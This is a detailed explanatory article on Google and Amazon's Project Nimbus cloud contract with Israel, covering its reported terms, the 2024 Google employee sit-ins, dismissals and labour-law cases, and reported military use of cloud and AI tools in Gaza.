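# Project Nimbus and the Tech-Worker Protests over Israel's Military Use of Cloud and AI

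## The 2021 contract and what its terms allow Israel to do

Project Nimbus is a contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and artificial intelligence services to the Israeli state. Israel's Finance Ministry awarded it in April 2021, at a value of about $1.2 billion, and its customers include civilian ministries, the military and the security services. Some of the two companies' employees have campaigned against it since that year, and the war in Gaza intensified the dispute. Much of the dispute concerns whether Google and Amazon could stop Israel from using their services in ways that the companies' rules forbid. The full contract is confidential, so the public knows its terms only from a tender document that Israel published, officials' briefings and leaks.

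### Background

A cloud provider rents out storage, computing power and software running in its data centres. The three that matter here are Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure. Customers pay for what they use instead of buying and maintaining their own servers, and they can rent AI models in the same way. A provider normally sets its conditions in its terms of service and in an acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do. It can cut off a customer that breaks these conditions.

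Israel's Finance Ministry ran the tender. The customers at the centre of the dispute are the Ministry of Defense, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), and Shin Bet, the domestic security agency. Unit 8200, the IDF's signals-intelligence unit, is also involved, though mainly as a customer of Microsoft.

Israel captured the West Bank in 1967 and has kept it under military occupation since. In a 2024 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, found the occupation unlawful. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, attacked Israel and killed about 1,200 people. Israel's subsequent war in Gaza has killed tens of thousands of Palestinians. A UN commission of inquiry and many human rights organisations have called Israel's conduct in Gaza genocide, which Israel denies.

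### The tender and the purchasing rule

Work on Nimbus began in early 2019. The *Nimbus Tender* page of Israel's Government Procurement Administration lists the Ministry of Defense and the IDF among the bodies that run the project with the Finance Ministry, so the military had a part in it from the start. Google and AWS beat Microsoft, Oracle and IBM for the contract. Orbach (2021) reported in *Amazon's AWS and Google big winners of Israel's $1.2 billion milestone cloud* that Oracle and Microsoft went to court in the final week to try to delay the announcement. The Finance Ministry still named the winners on 21 April 2021.

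Early descriptions of Nimbus's customers differed. In *Amazon and Google win Israel's Nimbus cloud tender*, the Israeli business daily Globes reported that ministries, government authorities and the IDF would all move to the new cloud. When AWS announced its Israeli data centres, it listed ministries, municipalities, government-owned companies and public sector organisations, but not the military. Much of the use is civilian. For example, IUCC, the Israeli universities' shared computing centre, buys Google and AWS services for academic research at Nimbus discounts.

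The government announced the signing on 24 May 2021. Scheer (2021), in *Israel signs cloud services deal with Amazon, Google*, reported for Reuters that both companies had also committed to purchases and industrial cooperation in Israel worth 20% of the contract's value. AWS still acknowledges that commitment in its *Israel Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026).

Communications Today's *Israel signs cloud services deal with Amazon, Google* contains a fuller account of the officials' briefing that day, from The Times of Israel. The plan was for six data centres in Israel. Until they were ready, Google and AWS would serve the government from Ireland, the Netherlands and Frankfurt, and would then move the data to Israel. Each company had to set up an Israeli subsidiary, subject to Israeli law, to build and run its centres with security-cleared employees. The contract initially runs for seven years,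 and Israel can extend it to 23 in total. After the first seven, Israel may add other suppliers or stop working with the current ones.

AWS opened its Israeli region, a cluster of data centres, in 2023. The reasons for building locally were as much legal as technical, since a foreign court has less power over a server in Israel than over one in Dublin. That protection is incomplete because most of the AI processing still took place abroad as of October 2025, according to Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code*.

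The $1.2 billion figure is imprecise. It is the dollar equivalent of NIS 4 billion (new Israeli shekels), which Solomon gave as the size of the tender in *Google, AWS win $1.2 billion Israel tender for cloud services*. At the May briefing, however, officials described NIS 4 billion as the minimum investment in the data centres. Neither figure is a cap on what Israel may spend.

Israel first posted a 63-page procurement document for Nimbus in 2021 and updated it as late as October 2023. Its appendix lists companies and offices "required to purchase" the services from the winning bidders, Google and AWS. The American investigative outlet The Intercept had the document translated from Hebrew and described it in *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon*. The listed bodies don't have to use the cloud, but if they do, they must buy from Google or AWS or petition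 two government procurement committees for an exemption.

The list includes the Bank of Israel, the Airports Authority and the Settlement Division, a quasi-governmental body that works to expand Israeli settlements in the West Bank. It also includes two state-owned arms makers. Rafael Advanced Defense Systems makes the Spike missile and the Iron Dome rocket-defence system. Israel Aerospace Industries makes the Heron drone, and its subsidiary Elta Systems, which specialises in electronic surveillance, is listed separately. The IDF has used both companies' weapons in Gaza. The two firms' inclusion on the list does not establish what they run on the cloud. The Intercept noted that the document does not specify which services they must buy, or from which of the two providers. Rafael announced in June 2023 that it had begun moving some "unclassified" work to AWS, but gave no details.

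### The clauses that limit the companies

Google and Amazon may not suspend service, which is both the best documented and the most disputed of the restrictions on them. At the May 2021 briefing, reporters asked whether the companies could shut the services down and leave Israel stranded. Zviel Ganz, a lawyer in the Finance Ministry's legal department, replied that "according to the tender requirements, the answer is no." Communications Today reported that the companies also could not deny service to particular government bodies. Ganz added that the ministry had modelled such scenarios when it wrote the tender.

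Four years later, leaked Finance Ministry papers, including a finalised version of the contract, revealed the reasons. The Guardian obtained the papers and investigated with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. Israeli officials had worried that a foreign court might order the companies to stop providing services, or that employees and shareholders might pressure them to. They were particularly concerned about European laws that let activists sue over a supplier's links to human rights violations. According to the papers, the contract therefore bars the companies from suspending service even if their policies change or Israel's use breaks their terms of service. A company that did so anyway would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Globes, which accused The Guardian of an anti-Israeli stance, described much the same arrangement, with arbitration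 for disputes and heavy sanctions for a company that withdraws unilaterally.

Microsoft had no such terms. Its contracts with the Israeli military are separate from Nimbus, and in September 2025 it withdrew some services from Unit 8200. According to The Wire, Google and Amazon beat Microsoft to the Nimbus contract partly because they were willing to accept the controls.

In December 2024, however, The New York Times' *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations* described internal Google documents on the negotiations. According to these documents, the Israeli government said that Google had the right to suspend customers who violated its terms of service and acceptable use policy. This is hard to reconcile with Ganz's answer or with the leaked contract. The right may cover only narrow breaches, such as spreading computer viruses, or Google's documents may record an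 assurance that was left out of the final contract. The evidence for a ban on suspension is stronger, since it includes a public statement by the customer's own lawyer and a finalised version of the contract, but only publication of the text would settle the matter.

Israel can also store and run nearly anything it wants. According to a leaked Finance Ministry analysis, it may "make use of any service" as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the companies' technology. State bodies may move to the cloud, or create there, "any content data they wish". The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) reported equivalent wording in the published tender document, which allows "any use of any service" in the supplier's catalogue. A companion document covers the digital marketplace, a store of other companies'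 software that Nimbus customers can run on the two clouds. It allows customers to bring in "vital systems of high sensitivity level" and explicitly excludes "permitted use" rules.

Only the first of the three limits concerns human rights, and the standard it applies is Israeli law. Both companies' acceptable use policies forbid customers to violate the legal rights of others or cause serious harm. But under the contract's reported wording, a security agency could, without breaching the contract, use the cloud to monitor Palestinians in the West Bank in a way that Israeli law permits and international law does not.

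A further clause determines whether the companies' own policies apply at all. The tender document states that Israel "has adjusted" the winning suppliers' service agreements and that only the resulting Adjusted Terms of Service govern the use of both clouds. The adjustments are unknown, and the Finance Ministry told The Intercept that the adjusted terms are confidential. In a memo written several months after the signing, the government noted with satisfaction that the providers had agreed to "subordinate" their own terms to the contract's.

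Google's account is different. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, told employees at an internal meeting in October 2024 that everything on its public cloud, including Nimbus, is subject to Google's acceptable use policy and terms of service. After the documents came out, a spokesperson repeated that the company had been clear about which terms govern Nimbus and that "nothing has changed", but would not discuss the adjusted terms. Both accounts can be literally true if the adjusted terms keep some version of Google's policy, but Google's own staff were not optimistic about how much force it would have. In a report written after the company won the bid and later obtained by The Intercept, they noted that where Google's terms conflicted with the government's "extensive and often ambiguous" requirements, the reading most advantageous to the customer would prevail.

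### The winking mechanism

One unusual reported clause concerns data handed to foreign investigators. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities compel a US cloud provider to hand over a customer's data even when it is stored abroad. Such an order often comes with a ban on telling the customer. Israeli officials wanted to know anyway, and according to the leaked papers, they had the companies agree to alert them through coded payments. The contract calls these payments "special compensation", and the arrangement became known as the winking mechanism.

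The code is the dialling prefix of the country that obtained the data, followed by zeros to make four digits, and the company pays that number in shekels. If a US court (+1) ordered AWS to surrender Israeli data and keep quiet about it, AWS would pay the Israeli government NIS 1,000, about $300 at the exchange rate of the time. The payment would be NIS 3,900 for Italy (+39) and, in an example from Globes, NIS 3,530 for Ireland (+353). Payment is due within 24 hours of the handover. If a company concludes that the gag order prevents it from signalling even the country, it must pay NIS 100,000, about $30,000, from which Israel would learn only that some foreign authority has its data. None of these payments would identify the legal case or the files.

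Several former US prosecutors told The Guardian that the arrangement was highly unusual and that the coded payments could break the companies' legal duty to keep a subpoena secret. One former government lawyer called it "awfully cute" and doubted that an American court would be sympathetic. Others thought it a clever workaround that might comply with the letter of the law, if not its spirit. The Wire quotes the drafters as noting that their demands "might collide" with US law, and that a company would then have to choose between violating the contract and violating its legal obligations.

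All three parties deny wrongdoing. Amazon said it has no "processes in place to circumvent our confidentiality obligations on lawfully binding orders". Google called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong". The Finance Ministry said the suggestion that it compels companies to break the law was baseless, and declined to disclose the terms. None of the three directly addressed whether the clause is in the contract, and Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted.

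Neither company answered when asked whether it had ever used the code, and no source shows that either has. The Globes article describes only what the contract requires, although its headline reads as if the payments were routine.

Google's own files provide some independent evidence of the clause's purpose, but not of the code itself. According to the files, Google had to notify Israel as early as possible of any legal scrutiny abroad and "Reject, Appeal, and Resist Foreign Government Access Requests". Google could not answer a law enforcement request without consulting the Israeli authorities, and in some cases needed their approval. Its staff wrote that this "could cause us to breach international legal orders / law".

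### What Google expected before it signed

Those files show that Google understood much of this in advance. On 10 December 2020 Edward du Boulay, a lawyer at the company, wrote to executives that winning would mean accepting "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". He warned that Israel would be able to change the contract unilaterally, and that Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages if Israel broke the rules on permitted use.

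A confidential risk report followed in January 2021, three months before the award, and The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* describes it. Google's staff estimated that an Israeli data centre would bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027. That is more than the contract is worth because it includes private customers, such as banks and the drug maker Teva. In the same body of papers, The New York Times found an estimate for Nimbus alone of $1.26 billion over seven years, including $525 million from the Ministry of Defense and $208 million from the rest of central government. Google expected the Ministry of Defense to be its largest source of Nimbus revenue, at roughly two-fifths of the total. These are forecasts, and no published figures show what the ministry has spent.

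The report weighed the revenue against the risk that Google's services would help customers violate human rights, or be linked to such violations, and gave "Israeli activity in the West Bank" as an example. Google would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the software and could not restrict what the Ministry of Defense or Shin Bet chose to move to the cloud. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, was to approve the bid personally, with full knowledge of these risks.

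According to the papers, Google would set up a Classified Team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information from the state that they could not share with the rest of the company. The team would also train with government security agencies and take part in joint drills. Google Cloud provided nothing comparable to any other country at the time, according to the first report. The second report, written after Google won the contract, warned that Israel could extend it to 23 years "with limited ability for Google to walk away".

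Google had also hired a human rights consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which recommended that it withhold AI and machine learning from the Israeli military and other sensitive customers, as Google had done in other countries. BSR also wanted Google to carry out human rights due diligence, checking whether its products or customers cause or contribute to abuses, and wanted Google's AI Principles written into the contract. Google had adopted the principles in 2018 after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon drone-video programme, and at the time they ruled out weapons and surveillance. The Israeli government did not add them to the contract, The New York Times reported, and Google did not withhold the AI tools.

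What Google knew matters legally as well as morally. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague who reviewed parts of the January report, told The Intercept that a court would probably ask whether Google "knew or should have known" that its software was being used to commit atrocities. A company that foresaw a risk and its own inability to monitor it would struggle to argue that it neither knew nor should have known. But there is essentially no precedent for holding a software supplier complicit in a customer's war crimes, and US courts have narrowed the main statute under which foreign victims might sue.

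Google's spokespeople have publicly relied on one statement, given almost word for word to several outlets. Google says Nimbus is for workloads (the programs and data a customer runs) that Israeli ministries place on its commercial cloud, and that the ministries agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. It also says the work is "not directed at" highly sensitive or classified workloads, or at military ones "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". When The Intercept asked how this fitted with two arms makers being required to be customers, the spokesperson repeated the statement and added that Google would not design or deploy AI applications as weapons or for mass surveillance.

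Google's phrase "directed at" describes what it says the contract is for, not what the customer may do with it. The denial also does not cover military workloads unrelated to weapons or intelligence. The internal reports partly support Google's account of classified work. They describe Nimbus as covering unclassified workloads from the Ministry of Defense and Shin Bet, with classified ones under a separate contract code-named Natrolite. Google did not respond when The Intercept asked about its involvement in Natrolite. It is not publicly known who holds that contract, what it covers or whether it went ahead.

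## Employee opposition, the April 2024 sit-ins and Google's dismissals

Google's employees had forced it out of a military contract before. In 2018 thousands of them signed a petition against Project Maven, which used Google's AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and several resigned. Management first defended the contract, then decided not to renew it.

Staff have had less influence since the Maven protest. Nolan (2026) interviewed Laura Nolan, a former employee who had resigned over Maven, for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. She said that Google responded to the protest by cracking down on internal communication, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs across the industry have further weakened workers. The Nimbus contract also differs from Maven, which Google could leave by letting it expire. Nimbus has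 an initial term of seven years and reportedly forbids the companies to suspend service.

Google had also dismissed activists before. In late 2019 it fired four engineers who had been organising at work. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that hears complaints of unlawful retaliation against workers, took the company to trial in August 2021. Fortune (2021) reported allegations that Google had fired employees for protesting against its work for a customer, US Customs and Border Protection. Google denied wrongdoing. Vice's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing* reported that the trial stalled after the judge ordered the company to release 1,507 documents about a union-avoidance consultancy, and that Google then settled. The settlement did not resolve whether US labour law protects a protest about a customer.

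### The 2021 letter and No Tech for Apartheid

On 12 October 2021, less than six months after the Nimbus award, The Guardian published an open letter from Google and Amazon employees. More than 90 people at Google and more than 300 at Amazon had signed it internally, and they stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. They called on both companies to withdraw from Nimbus and cut all ties with the Israeli military. They argued that the contract would allow more surveillance of Palestinians and unlawful collection of their data, and would help Israel expand its settlements in the West Bank. The roughly 400 signatories were a tiny share of the companies' combined workforce of well over a million, although fear of retaliation may have kept some sympathisers from signing.

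The campaign to cancel Nimbus is called No Tech for Apartheid. It combines Google and Amazon workers with outside groups, chiefly the Muslim-led MPower Change and Jewish Voice for Peace. Some sources say these two groups launched it in 2022. But Hasan Ibraheem, a former Google employee and campaign organiser, told Kabas, who writes the newsletter The Handbasket, in April 2024 that it had been running for about three years, "ever since Project Nimbus was created". The earlier date is more plausible, at least for the workers' side, because the open letter and an internal "drop Nimbus" petition were both circulating in October 2021.

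How far this was a staff movement is also disputed. After a protest outside Google's San Francisco offices in December 2023, the company told KQED that the people organising against Nimbus "largely don't work at Google". KQED's reporter found that most of the protesters that evening did not, though a few did. By April 2024, according to Time, more than 200 Google workers had joined No Tech for Apartheid. They were a small fraction of Google's staff, but enough to organise protests inside its buildings.

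### Conflict inside Google before the sit-ins

Ariel Koren, a marketing manager for Google's educational products, was one of the first employees to oppose Nimbus openly. Her case became public in March 2022, after Google told her to move to São Paulo or lose her job, with a 17-day deadline. Koren believed this was punishment for her activism and complained to Google's human resources department and the NLRB. She resigned that August, a few weeks after leaked training materials described the AI tools offered under Nimbus.

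Neither complaint succeeded. Google said it had investigated and found no retaliation, and the NLRB dismissed the case for lack of evidence. The dismissal does not rule out a link between Koren's activism and the order to move, because an employer's motive is hard to prove from outside.

The war in Gaza intensified the conflict. A lawsuit by Skaf, a former employee and Arab woman who joined Google in 2009, contains the most detailed account of the following months. Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026) reproduces the judge's summary of her allegations, which no court has yet tested. According to the summary, the team that moderates Google's internal forums advised employees on 12 October 2023 to avoid discussing events in Israel and Palestine. In December Skaf reported a colleague's post that read "Israel will prevail". The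 moderators left it up, apparently because it predated the guidance. She then posted a Palestinian flag with the words "Palestine will prevail", and they removed it and temporarily banned her from the platform.

On 4 March 2024 a Google Cloud software engineer interrupted a speech by the head of Google's Israeli business at a technology conference in New York, shouting "I refuse to build technology that empowers genocide". A video of the protest spread widely. Google fired the engineer within days, citing interference with an event it sponsored.

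Two days after the speech, Skaf asked on an internal forum whether Google should cancel Nimbus "to avoid complicity in war crimes". Some colleagues replied with memes accusing her of a "predictably hateful agenda" and of supporting terrorists. Moderators removed some of the memes. The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, then published her name, work location and profile picture alongside screenshots of her posts. On 14 March she complained to Google about harassment. She alleges that talks about transferring her to a better position ended immediately afterwards. Later that month she helped plan the sit-ins.

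### The sit-ins of 16 April 2024

Ibraheem said the organisers chose a sit-in because they had "tried basically every avenue possible" to get executives to talk to them. In Democracy Now!'s *Nine Google Workers Arrested at Sit-In Protesting Firm's Work with Israel*, Emaan Haseem, a software engineer in Sunnyvale, California, listed three demands: that Google drop Nimbus, protect its Arab, Muslim and Palestinian workers from harassment and retaliation, and recognise Nimbus as a workplace health and safety concern. Skaf's complaint gives a similar list, including a "mental health crisis" among employees that the organisers blamed on the project.

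In New York, the group announced the sit-in at 11:55 a.m., a participant told the World Socialist Web Site (2024), a far-left outlet sympathetic to the protest. Zelda Montes, another participant, recalled in an NPR report carried by KQED that they unfurled a 15-foot banner reading "No tech for genocide" down an open staircase. The protesters occupied a common area on the tenth floor, where they gave speeches, handed out leaflets, read poems and played Uno. The participant who spoke to the World Socialist Web Site said the first hour was fairly calm as a crowd gathered, including opponents of the protest.

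Security staff then told the group to leave or face arrest. Four people replied that they would stay until Google dropped Nimbus. According to the participant, the guards were not allowed to touch them, so the company called the police, who arrived about eight hours after the first warning. Del Valle reported in The Verge that the final warning came at about 9:45 p.m. Police handcuffed the four at around 10 p.m. and held them in jail for about three and a half hours.

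The Sunnyvale group entered the Building 4 office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. They read out their demands there, as KTVU's *'Googlers against Genocide' protest in Sunnyvale, employees arrested* reported, while several dozen other demonstrators, some of them Google employees, protested outside. Another group of workers gathered near Kurian's office on the sixth floor to support those inside. The Cupertino Courier (2024) counted about 80 employees in the whole Sunnyvale protest. Police arrested five of them for trespassing.

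The Forward's *9 Google employees arrested and 28 fired after sit-in* reported that the arrests at both sites took place at about 10 p.m. Eastern time (7 p.m. in California), eight to ten hours after the protests began. Some reports also list Seattle as a protest site, but all nine known arrests were in New York and Sunnyvale. There appears to be no published account of what became of the nine trespass charges.

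### The dismissals and the dispute over who took part

Google cut off the protesters' access to its systems and put them on administrative leave while the sit-ins were still under way. On the evening of 17 April, Chris Rackow, its head of global security, announced in a memo to all staff that the company had dismissed 28 employees after an investigation. That was three times the number arrested. The following week it dismissed more employees, about 20 by the organisers' count.

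Google gave the figure of 28 dismissals. The often repeated total of about 50 comes from a 22 April statement by No Tech for Apartheid, and Google declined to confirm it, according to National Review. That total may include people who kept their jobs for a time. An Associated Press report carried by KXLF, *Fired Google workers ousted over Israeli contract protests file complaint*, described the workers' NLRB complaint as covering about 50 people whom Google had fired or placed on leave.

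Google justified the dismissals by citing the protesters' conduct rather than their opinions. A spokesperson told Gizmodo, in an article carried by Quartz, that "physically impeding other employees' work" and keeping them out of company facilities clearly broke its policies. NBC Miami's *Google terminates 28 employees after multi-city protests* reproduced Rackow's memo, which also accused the protesters of defacing property and making colleagues feel threatened. Fortune (2024) reported that on 18 April Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to staff that the company's mission of organising the world's information "supersedes everything else" and that the office was no place to debate politics.

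The organisers replied that the sit-ins were peaceful, and that even the workers who refused to leave had damaged nothing and threatened nobody. They called the dismissals illegal and said Google had also punished bystanders. Two employees who took part in California told Bloomberg that some of those dismissed had been outside the offices, and that security had scanned only some participants' badges, so it was unclear how the company had identified the rest. In response, Google told ESG Dive that it had "carefully confirmed and reconfirmed" that every person it dismissed was "directly and definitively involved in disruption inside our buildings".

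The nine people arrested openly refused to leave, so the dispute is mainly about the other 40 or so. Google has not published its evidence against them individually, and "involved in disruption" could describe anything from blocking a corridor to standing near Kurian's office in support. Both positions might be true of some people, if Google counted those who joined the protest inside but went outside before the arrests.

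Other employees objected to the protest, but the evidence about them comes almost entirely from the two sides. Google said that colleagues felt unsafe. The New York participant mentioned a crowd of "Zionists", and Skaf's complaint describes hostile posts by co-workers. None of this shows how Google's staff as a whole viewed Nimbus.

### Whether US labour law protects such a protest

On 29 April 2024 the dismissed workers filed a charge against Google with the NLRB, asking for their jobs back. They said Google had retaliated against a peaceful protest "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work". They had to show such a connection because the National Labor Relations Act gives private-sector employees, unionised or not, the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", but not a general right to free speech at work.

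In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court read this phrase broadly, as covering employees' efforts to improve their working conditions or otherwise "improve their lot as employees". But it added that at some point the link between a protest and the workers' own interests becomes too weak for the phrase to apply. A demand for safer offices is clearly protected, but a demand that the employer drop a customer because of what the customer does abroad probably isn't protected on its own. The Board has long held that the Act does not cover employees' attempts to steer a business's overall direction or influence its product.

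Many protests mix the two kinds of demand. In its 2024 *Home Depot* decision, the Board held that a protest is protected if one of its objectives is to improve working conditions, even if that is not the main one. The employee in that case had refused to remove the letters "BLM", for Black Lives Matter, from a work apron. The Board linked the slogan to earlier group complaints about racial discrimination in the same store. An appeals court refused to enforce the decision in 2025, but on other grounds.

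The closest guidance for the Google case comes from a Microsoft case in July 2026. Microsoft had dismissed two employees who organised a vigil and walkout at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington, to protest against its Israeli contracts. In the NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026), agency lawyers concluded that the dismissals were lawful. The event was meant to make Microsoft cut its ties with Israel, raise awareness of Gaza and collect money for relief. Its only connection to working conditions was that the invitation linked indirectly to a months-old petition, which included a demand about employees' safety. The lawyers also rejected the argument that the contracts could damage Microsoft's reputation, then its profits and eventually its employees' pay.

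Google's protesters have a better argument on this point. Two of their three demands concerned their own treatment at work, and they made those demands as part of the sit-in. Skaf had complained to the company a month earlier, which suggests that at least one organiser's grievance about harassment was real and not an afterthought. But the agency's lawyers cited a 2012 appeals court ruling, *Ampersand Publishing v. NLRB*, under which workers cannot gain protection by "wrapping an unprotected goal in a protected one". Google could argue that the harassment and safety demands served this purpose, especially as the four people in New York said they would leave only when the company dropped Nimbus.

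The occupation is a separate obstacle, because employees can lose legal protection through how they protest as well as why. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Fansteel* (1939) that an employer could fire strikers who had seized its buildings. The Board is more lenient towards short, peaceful stoppages on company premises. Since its *Quietflex* decision in 2005, it has weighed factors such as how long workers stayed, whether they stopped others from working or kept the owner from using its property, and whether they had been told to leave. The length of the sit-ins (eight to ten hours), the repeated warnings and the occupation of an executive's private office all favour Google. These arguments are much weaker against employees who left when asked, and they hardly apply to those who were never inside. Those employees' cases would depend mostly on the purpose of the protest and what Google can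 prove they did.

The law may also be moving against the workers. The NLRB's general counsel, Crystal Carey, wants the Board to overturn *Home Depot*, according to a footnote in the Microsoft memo highlighted in Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026), which was written by lawyers who represent employers. In September 2026 the Board's Republican majority dropped tests that had given workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. The Microsoft memo, however, is staff advice on one case and does not bind the Board. Hugh Murray, an employment lawyer quoted in McCarter's *New NLRB memo shows limited labor protections for political protest*, cautioned that these cases depend heavily on their facts and that a Board under another administration could decide differently.

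The NLRB's docket page, *Google, LLC* (2024), still listed the Google charge as open in May 2026, two years after the filing, and there is no public sign of a ruling or settlement since.

Some of the dismissed workers have made more progress in federal court under a different law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to retaliate against people who oppose discrimination at work. In April 2025 a group of them filed *Anderson v. Google LLC* in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, arguing that the sit-ins had opposed discrimination against Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff. Google asked Judge Beth Labson Freeman to dismiss the suit, arguing that the protest was too unreasonable and disruptive for Title VII to protect, according to a 2025 procedural order in the case. In September 2025 she refused to dismiss the Title VII claims because the court needed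 more facts, HR Dive reported, but she dismissed some state and local claims. Skaf sued separately in New York, where Judge Jesse Furman let part of her case proceed in July 2026 and dismissed the rest.

Neither ruling decided whether Google broke the law. The Title VII suits also depend on the complaints about discrimination, so the workers could win compensation or get their old jobs back, but a victory would not establish a right to protest against Nimbus itself.

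## The AI tools Nimbus supplies and their reported military use

The protesters' main charge is that Nimbus helps the Israeli military watch and kill Palestinians. The evidence comes from leaks, anonymous officials and a few public remarks, and is easy to overinterpret. A tool's presence in the Nimbus catalogue does not mean the military bought it or loaded data into it. Even if the military did both, it may never have used the tool in an operation. The military also buys cloud services outside Nimbus, from Microsoft and through other contracts, so evidence about its use of "the cloud" may not concern Nimbus.

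### The tools on offer in 2022

For more than a year after the award, most of Google's staff did not know which services Nimbus included. The Intercept's *Documents Reveal Advanced AI Tools Google Is Selling to Israel* (2022) gave the first detailed account in July 2022. Jack Poulson, director of the watchdog group Tech Inquiry, had found the address of a Nimbus training portal in Israeli contracting documents. Anyone could open the portal, and its slides and videos covered the full range of Google Cloud's machine-learning tools.

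These materials show which tools were available, but not how any agency used them. Most were standard materials that Google gives to cloud customers everywhere, though some carried a logo that merged Google's with the Israeli flag. They mentioned online courses for particular agencies and gave the Ministry of Defense as an example, so its staff were among the intended users.

One of the tools, Cloud Vision, is a model that Google has already trained, so customers can use it immediately. The customer submits a picture and gets back a list of what it probably contains, with a confidence score for each item. Vision can find a face and locate its features, but Google limited it to detection, so it does not identify the person.

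The slides also advertised sentiment analysis, said to assess the emotional content of pictures, speech and writing. Rating a text as positive or negative is routine, but inferring what people feel from their faces has little scientific support. Microsoft had announced a month earlier that it would drop this kind of inference from Azure. In Google's own demonstration, Vision rated the giant grinning face at the entrance to Luna Park, an amusement park in Sydney, "very unlikely" to show any of the example emotions. It was also more confident that the site was a Hindu temple (74%) than an amusement park (64%).

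AutoML worried some Google employees more, because customers use it to train models on their own data. Suppose an agency wants roadside cameras to recognise one type of pick-up truck. It uploads several thousand of its own photographs, each labelled "this type" or "other". AutoML uses most of them to train a model on Google's computers and the rest to measure how often the model is wrong. The agency then downloads the model and installs it on the cameras, which classify passing vehicles without connecting to Google. Nobody at Google can see where the cameras are or what happens after one of them reports a match.

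One presentation described this kind of offline "edge" use. A customer could follow the same steps with labelled photographs of people to build its own face recogniser, despite the limit on Vision. Google's AI Principles may not have covered such a model either. In 2022 the company suggested that the principles applied only to "custom AI work" and not to customers' general use of its products, according to The Intercept's *Google Won’t Say Anything About Israel Using Its Photo Software*.

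In a recorded webinar, someone asked whether Nimbus could process data to determine if a person was lying. The Google engineer leading the session joked that he was scared to answer, then said that in principle it could. A colleague added that with enough of the right data, a customer could train a model to estimate this from a person's voice. Researchers have found no reliable way to detect lies from voices or faces, and The Intercept found no sign that Israel had built such a system.

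### Colonel Dembinsky's talk and the intelligence on AWS

Colonel Racheli Dembinsky gave the first public confirmation that the Israeli military was using commercial clouds in the Gaza war. She commanded Mamram, the unit that provides data processing for the whole military, and was speaking to about 100 people at a conference near Tel Aviv on 10 July 2024. +972 and Local Call obtained a recording of her talk and published an investigation that August. Responsible Statecraft reposted it as *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza*.

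Mamram already ran an "operational cloud" on the military's own servers. Dembinsky called it a weapons platform, with applications for marking bombing targets, watching live drone footage and controlling fire. When the ground invasion began in late October 2023, a surge of new users overloaded the system. Mamram switched on all its spare servers and set up another data centre, but this wasn't enough, so the military turned to the "civilian world". Dembinsky said the companies' AI was even more important than their storage, and that working with them had given the military "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza.

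Her slides twice showed the logos of AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, but she did not specify what the military had bought from each or how it had helped. Because she was the officer responsible, her talk is strong evidence that the military bought cloud services for the war and found them useful, but it does not tie any particular use to Nimbus. Gaby Portnoy, the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, did name the contract that year. He told a conference that thanks to the Nimbus public cloud "phenomenal things are happening during the fighting", according to The Jerusalem Post, which cited an Israeli trade publication. He said he would not elaborate, so it is unclear which tools he meant, or which company's.

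Three intelligence sources told +972 that Amazon Web Services (AWS) provided the Military Intelligence Directorate with a server farm for material gathered through mass surveillance of Gaza. The material included billions of audio files, which take up far more space than text and would not fit on the military's servers. One source described working at two screens, one connected to the military's private systems and the other to AWS, and placing "orders from Amazon" for information.

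Three people who took part in the military's attacks said the AWS system had supplied "supplementary information" before some air strikes on suspected militants, and that some of these strikes killed many civilians. One intelligence source recalled using it to find out who was in a large building where a senior Hamas commander was hiding among hundreds of refugees and sick people. The military called off a strike on the building because it could not tell where inside he was and feared further damage to Israel's image. Defence sources considered the material on AWS "negligible" in operational terms compared with what the military kept on its own systems.

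This is the most direct claim that a Nimbus company's services contributed to lethal operations, and it rests on anonymous interviews. One named witness, Anatoly Kushnir, supports part of it. Kushnir, whose firm Comm-IT has helped military units move to the cloud, said that the operational side was "definitely not there" but that some intelligence was. AWS did not deny the report. In Dawn's *Israeli army utilises tech giants to store data for its incursion* (2024), AWS said only that it was focused on making its technology available to all customers, wherever they are. Google and Microsoft did not comment.

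+972 could not confirm that the military had bought this storage through Nimbus. A defence source said that most new wartime contracts with the cloud companies went through Nimbus, but the military can also use the Defense Ministry's own tenders or earlier contracts. The military had been using the surveillance system in Gaza since at least the end of 2022, after the Nimbus award but before AWS opened its Israeli data centres, so the date does not show which contract the military used. The evidence that the military was moving some of its systems to Nimbus is stronger. In May 2024 it advertised on its website for an expert to help transfer them "into the public cloud (Nimbus)". The advertisement also mentioned Sirius, a planned cloud for classified systems with no connection to the internet, for which Israel had not yet signed a contract.

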